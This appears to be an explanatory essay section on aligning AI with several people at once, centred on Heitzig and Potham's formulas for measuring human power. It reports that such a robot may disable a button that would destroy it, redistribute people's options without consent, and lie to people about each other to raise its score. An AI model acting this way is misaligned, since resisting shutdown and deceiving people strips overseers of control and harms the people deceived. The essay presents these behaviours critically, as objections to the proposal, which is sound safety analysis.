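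The robot in their model learns by watching people work for themselves before it takes over, so people who mislead it give up some of their own reward. Suppose Ana earns 5 points a day by doing the work she prefers and 3 by pretending to prefer something else, so pretending loses her 2 points for each day she works. If the pretence persuades the robot to choose work that earns her 1 extra point a day, she gains overall only if the robot works more than twice as many days as she does. A second paper that year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), showed that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. A robot that does nearly all the work for them therefore loses this protection against being misled.

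Honest information still doesn't determine how to combine people's interests. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) trains a model on feedback from several parties. It first estimates each party's rewards from their comparisons of answers, then applies whichever welfare function the designer has chosen. More data improves the estimates but gives no reason to prefer maximizing the total reward over maximizing the reward of the worst-off party. The paper describes even equal weights as a normative choice.

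### Comparing people by their power to attain goals

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed comparing people by how many goals they could attain instead of by their rewards. The robot needs a list of possible goals, a model of how the world works and a model of how each person would behave given each goal, but it doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. Their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives a revised version of the measure from explicit axioms.

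#### The chance of attaining a goal

A goal $g$ is a set of states in which it counts as attained. The capability of person $h$ to attain it from state $s$ is

$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in g\\ 0 & \text{if everything ends in } s \text{ and } s\notin g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^{g}(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. If Carla is certain to reach the street in two steps and $\gamma_h$ is 0.9, her capability is 0.81. If the lift is out of order half the time and she then cannot get there at all, it is about 0.41.

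The axioms require capability to be 0 only for goals that the person has no chance of attaining, and 1 only for goals they have attained. Until a goal is attained, capability must depend only on the possible capabilities one step later, and rise when those rise. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

#### Individual power

A person's power, in bits, is

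$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is a preference for reliability, with 2 as the suggested value. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits. Someone with two certain goals has 1 bit, while someone with four goals, each with a 50% chance, has 0 bits, because 4 × 0.25 is 1.

Each part of the formula comes from particular axioms:

- *The sum*: Adding an unattainable goal must change nothing. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it must not affect which of them gives the person more power.
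- *The exponent*: Discounting every capability equally must not change the ranking of two situations, and reliable goals must count for more than unreliable ones. Only a power function with $\zeta$ above 1 satisfies both.
- *The logarithm*: Power over unrelated things must add up. If Carla can choose any of four meals and, separately, any of eight films, she has 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

#### Aggregate power

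The robot combines everyone's power at one moment as

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where $\xi$ is the aversion to inequality. With $\xi$ at 1, two people with 2 bits each score $-\log_2(0.25+0.25)=1.0$. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the score is $-\log_2(0.125+0.5)$, or about 0.68, although the total is still 4 bits.

Several axioms lead to this form. All people count alike, and more power for anyone raises the score. Someone whose power is equal in two situations does not affect how those situations rank. Adding an all-powerful person to the group must not change the score, so the formula concentrates on people with little power. Discounting all capabilities equally must not change the ranking. The exponential then follows from assuming either that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, or that some losses are too large for any gain to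 an equally powerful person to offset.

A robot that added up people's empowerment could trap Ben behind the boxes in the hallway, but one using this formula would not. If blocking Ben's door leaves Ana with 6 bits and Ben with 0, $P$ is about −0.02. If putting the boxes along the walls leaves them with 3 and 2 bits, $P$ is 1.42. $P$ cannot rise above 0 while Ben has 0 bits, however many Ana gains.

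More generally, taking a person's last bit outweighs any gain to $k$ others who also start with 1 bit, as long as

$$k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

With $\xi$ at 1, this protects a person against the interests of only one other. If Ana, Ben and Carla each have 1 bit, the robot may take Carla's bit to raise Ana and Ben to 3 bits each, because that raises $P$ from −0.58 to −0.32. Protecting her against a thousand others requires a $\xi$ of about 10, which makes the formula very similar to the worst-off rule. The guarantee also doesn't protect a person against the interests of someone who starts with less. If Ben has 0 bits and Carla has 1, the robot can raise $P$ by taking Carla's bit to raise Ben to 3.

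Ordinary trade-offs remain possible. Heitzig and Potham calculate that with $\xi = 1$, when two people have the same large number of options, taking one option from the first is acceptable if the second gains at least two. If the second person starts with twice as many options as the first, they must gain at least five.

#### Long-term power

The last step covers the future, with its uncertainty. Let $D_u=2^{-\eta P(s_u)}$ measure how little power people have at time $u$. Long-term power is then

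$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(D_t+\gamma_r D_{t+1}+\gamma_r^2 D_{t+2}+\dots\big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor, $\eta$ is its aversion to inequality between times, and $\rho$ is its aversion to uncertainty. With $\eta$ and $\rho$ set to 1 and no discounting, an aggregate power of 2 bits at each of two moments scores 1.0, while 3 bits followed by 1 bit scores 0.68, just as for two people. The axioms for this step allow three types of formula for time and three for uncertainty, and Heitzig and Potham chose the ones that discourage unevenness and risk.

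The robot picks each action with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where $Q$ is the long-term power it expects after the action, so it doesn't always take the action with the highest $Q$. With $\beta_r$ at 5, an action whose $Q$ is one bit higher is 32 times as likely to be picked. This randomness is meant to limit the damage if the measure misses some important aspect of power.

#### What the comparison still assumes

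Capabilities lie between 0 and 1 for everyone, so nobody can dominate the result by having enormous rewards. But the comparison now depends on the list of goals. If Ana can reach four rooms, she has 2 bits when the designer counts each room as a goal, but 4 bits when the designer counts each corner of each room. She would then look more powerful and receive less help, although she can do nothing new. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges this risk and suggests treating every possible state as a goal for everyone, but the result still depends on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states. Like empowerment, the measure also ignores how much each goal matters to a person, because it counts all goals equally.

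### How such a robot would behave

Heitzig and Potham worked out what a robot with this objective would do in several simple situations.

*Limited menus*: People make more mistakes when they have more options. If $\beta_h$ measures how reliably a person picks what serves their goal, the best number of options is about

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\beta_h$ at 3 and $\zeta$ at 2, this is 19 options. A menu of that size gives the person 2.4 bits, while one with 64 options gives only 1.9 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding options.

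Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of a goal by 1%. The person's capability is then 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once.

The robot makes *commitments* to react in known ways, for example by labelling its buttons, because people can plan better if they know what it will do.

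The robot usually lets people pause it, since a pause only interrupts its help, but it disables any button that would destroy it and end that help permanently. In one example, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 on the model's scale. The robot leaves the pause button working if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one in eleven steps, and otherwise disables it.

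These are calculations about small models, most of them with a single person. The 2025 paper also reports an experiment in which a simulated person on a grid was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The grid held only one person, so the experiment could not test how the robot weighs people against each other. The 2026 paper leaves further tests to a companion paper, which Heitzig and Potham had apparently not published by early December 2026.

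### Objections to managing power

A robot that prevents its own destruction is a serious problem for a safety proposal. The robot keeps the button disabled because its model predicts that people are better off with its help. If the model overestimates how useful the robot is, people have more reason to destroy the robot, and it has more reason to stop them. Heitzig and Potham list this behaviour as possibly undesirable, but reply that it may not be bad because it occurs only when it increases people's power as the formula measures it. Their reply assumes that the formula and the model are right, which people trying to destroy the robot would doubt. Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, and they call for independent attempts to break the method.

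They suggest two changes that might help. The robot could assume a small chance that it will become corrupted and start to reduce people's power, which would make a working destroy button more valuable. They don't calculate how large this chance would have to be. Or the robot could serve a principal in the ordinary way and use the measure only as a limit, rejecting actions that it expects to lower people's long-term power. This robot would not be trying to maximise people's power, but it might still refuse to let itself be destroyed if it counted the loss of its help as a reduction in that power.

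The robot may also redistribute power without anyone's consent. If Ana has 5 bits and Carla has 1, $P$ is 0.91. Cutting Ana to 3 bits and raising Carla to 2 increases $P$ to 1.42, so the robot would take three quarters of Ana's 32 options to double Carla's two. People who think the original distribution was unfair may welcome this, but Ana might have earned her options or been promised them, and the formula accounts for neither. A designer could add a rule against making anyone worse off, but then the robot could not help Carla if doing so would make Ana even slightly worse off.

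Finally, the robot may manipulate what people expect of each other. Suppose Ana and Ben each clean the kitchen only if they believe the other does. The robot could falsely tell each of them that the other always cleans. Both would start cleaning and could then cook more meals, so the lie would raise their measured power. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. The penalty would discourage such lies, but somebody would have to choose another weight.

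### Who counts and who decides

Every rule in this section needs a list of people. The flat's visitors, its neighbours and next year's tenants might all have an interest in the ramp. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over who counts as human and over *population ethics*, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist.

Their formula is safer for a fixed group than for a changing population. Two people with 2 bits each score 1.0, but three score only 0.42, because each additional person adds to the sum inside the logarithm. A robot that could influence the number of people would therefore have an incentive to keep it low. If the formula dropped people when they died, a death could even raise the score. Keeping the dead in the formula with no power would prevent this, but the robot would still have an incentive to discourage births.

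Somebody also has to choose the weights. Hall and colleagues observe that in automated systems that share out scarce resources, this choice mostly follows industry convention. In their example, a grid operator has to cut back several households' solar power. The operator can minimise the total cut, minimise the largest cut, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of what each household may supply. The last rule is equivalent to Nash welfare and never cuts anyone off completely. Each rule has a reasonable justification, such as producing more renewable energy or treating the grid as a public good, so an engineer who picks one has made a political decision.

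*Pluralistic alignment*, which aims to make AI systems serve people with different values, makes such choices more visible. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism in a model's answers. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all reasonable views, a *steerable* model can adopt a particular view on request, and a *distributional* model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. They also found that the usual alignment training may reduce distributional pluralism. On a scale where 0 means identical, the distance between the language model Gemma's answers and Americans' answers to survey questions rose from 0.36 before this training to 0.52 afterward. The other models they tested on these questions changed in the same direction by different amounts, and all of them date from 2024 or earlier.

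These ideas apply more easily to answers than to actions. An assistant can explain the case for both the workspace and the ramp, but the robot has time to build only one. If it tried to reflect the residents' opinions in proportion, it would have to pick a plan at random, with the odds set by how many residents favor each.

For collective decisions, Sorensen and colleagues propose a *jury*, a chosen group of people who rate the options. The system then uses a welfare function to combine their ratings. The jury could represent a whole population or give extra places to people who bear most of the harm, such as users harassed in an online community. The method assumes that the jurors' ratings are comparable, and some philosophers deny that values can be traded off on a single scale.

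Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, argue that choosing whom to include and how to weight them is a policy question that statistics cannot settle. They suggest that systems weight perspectives by expertise, fairness and institutional role as well as by how common each one is, and record whose perspectives contributed to a decision so that people can contest it. They have not yet built and tested such a system. The flat's residents could vote on the robot's weights, but someone would first have to decide whether the landlord who bought the robot gets a vote.
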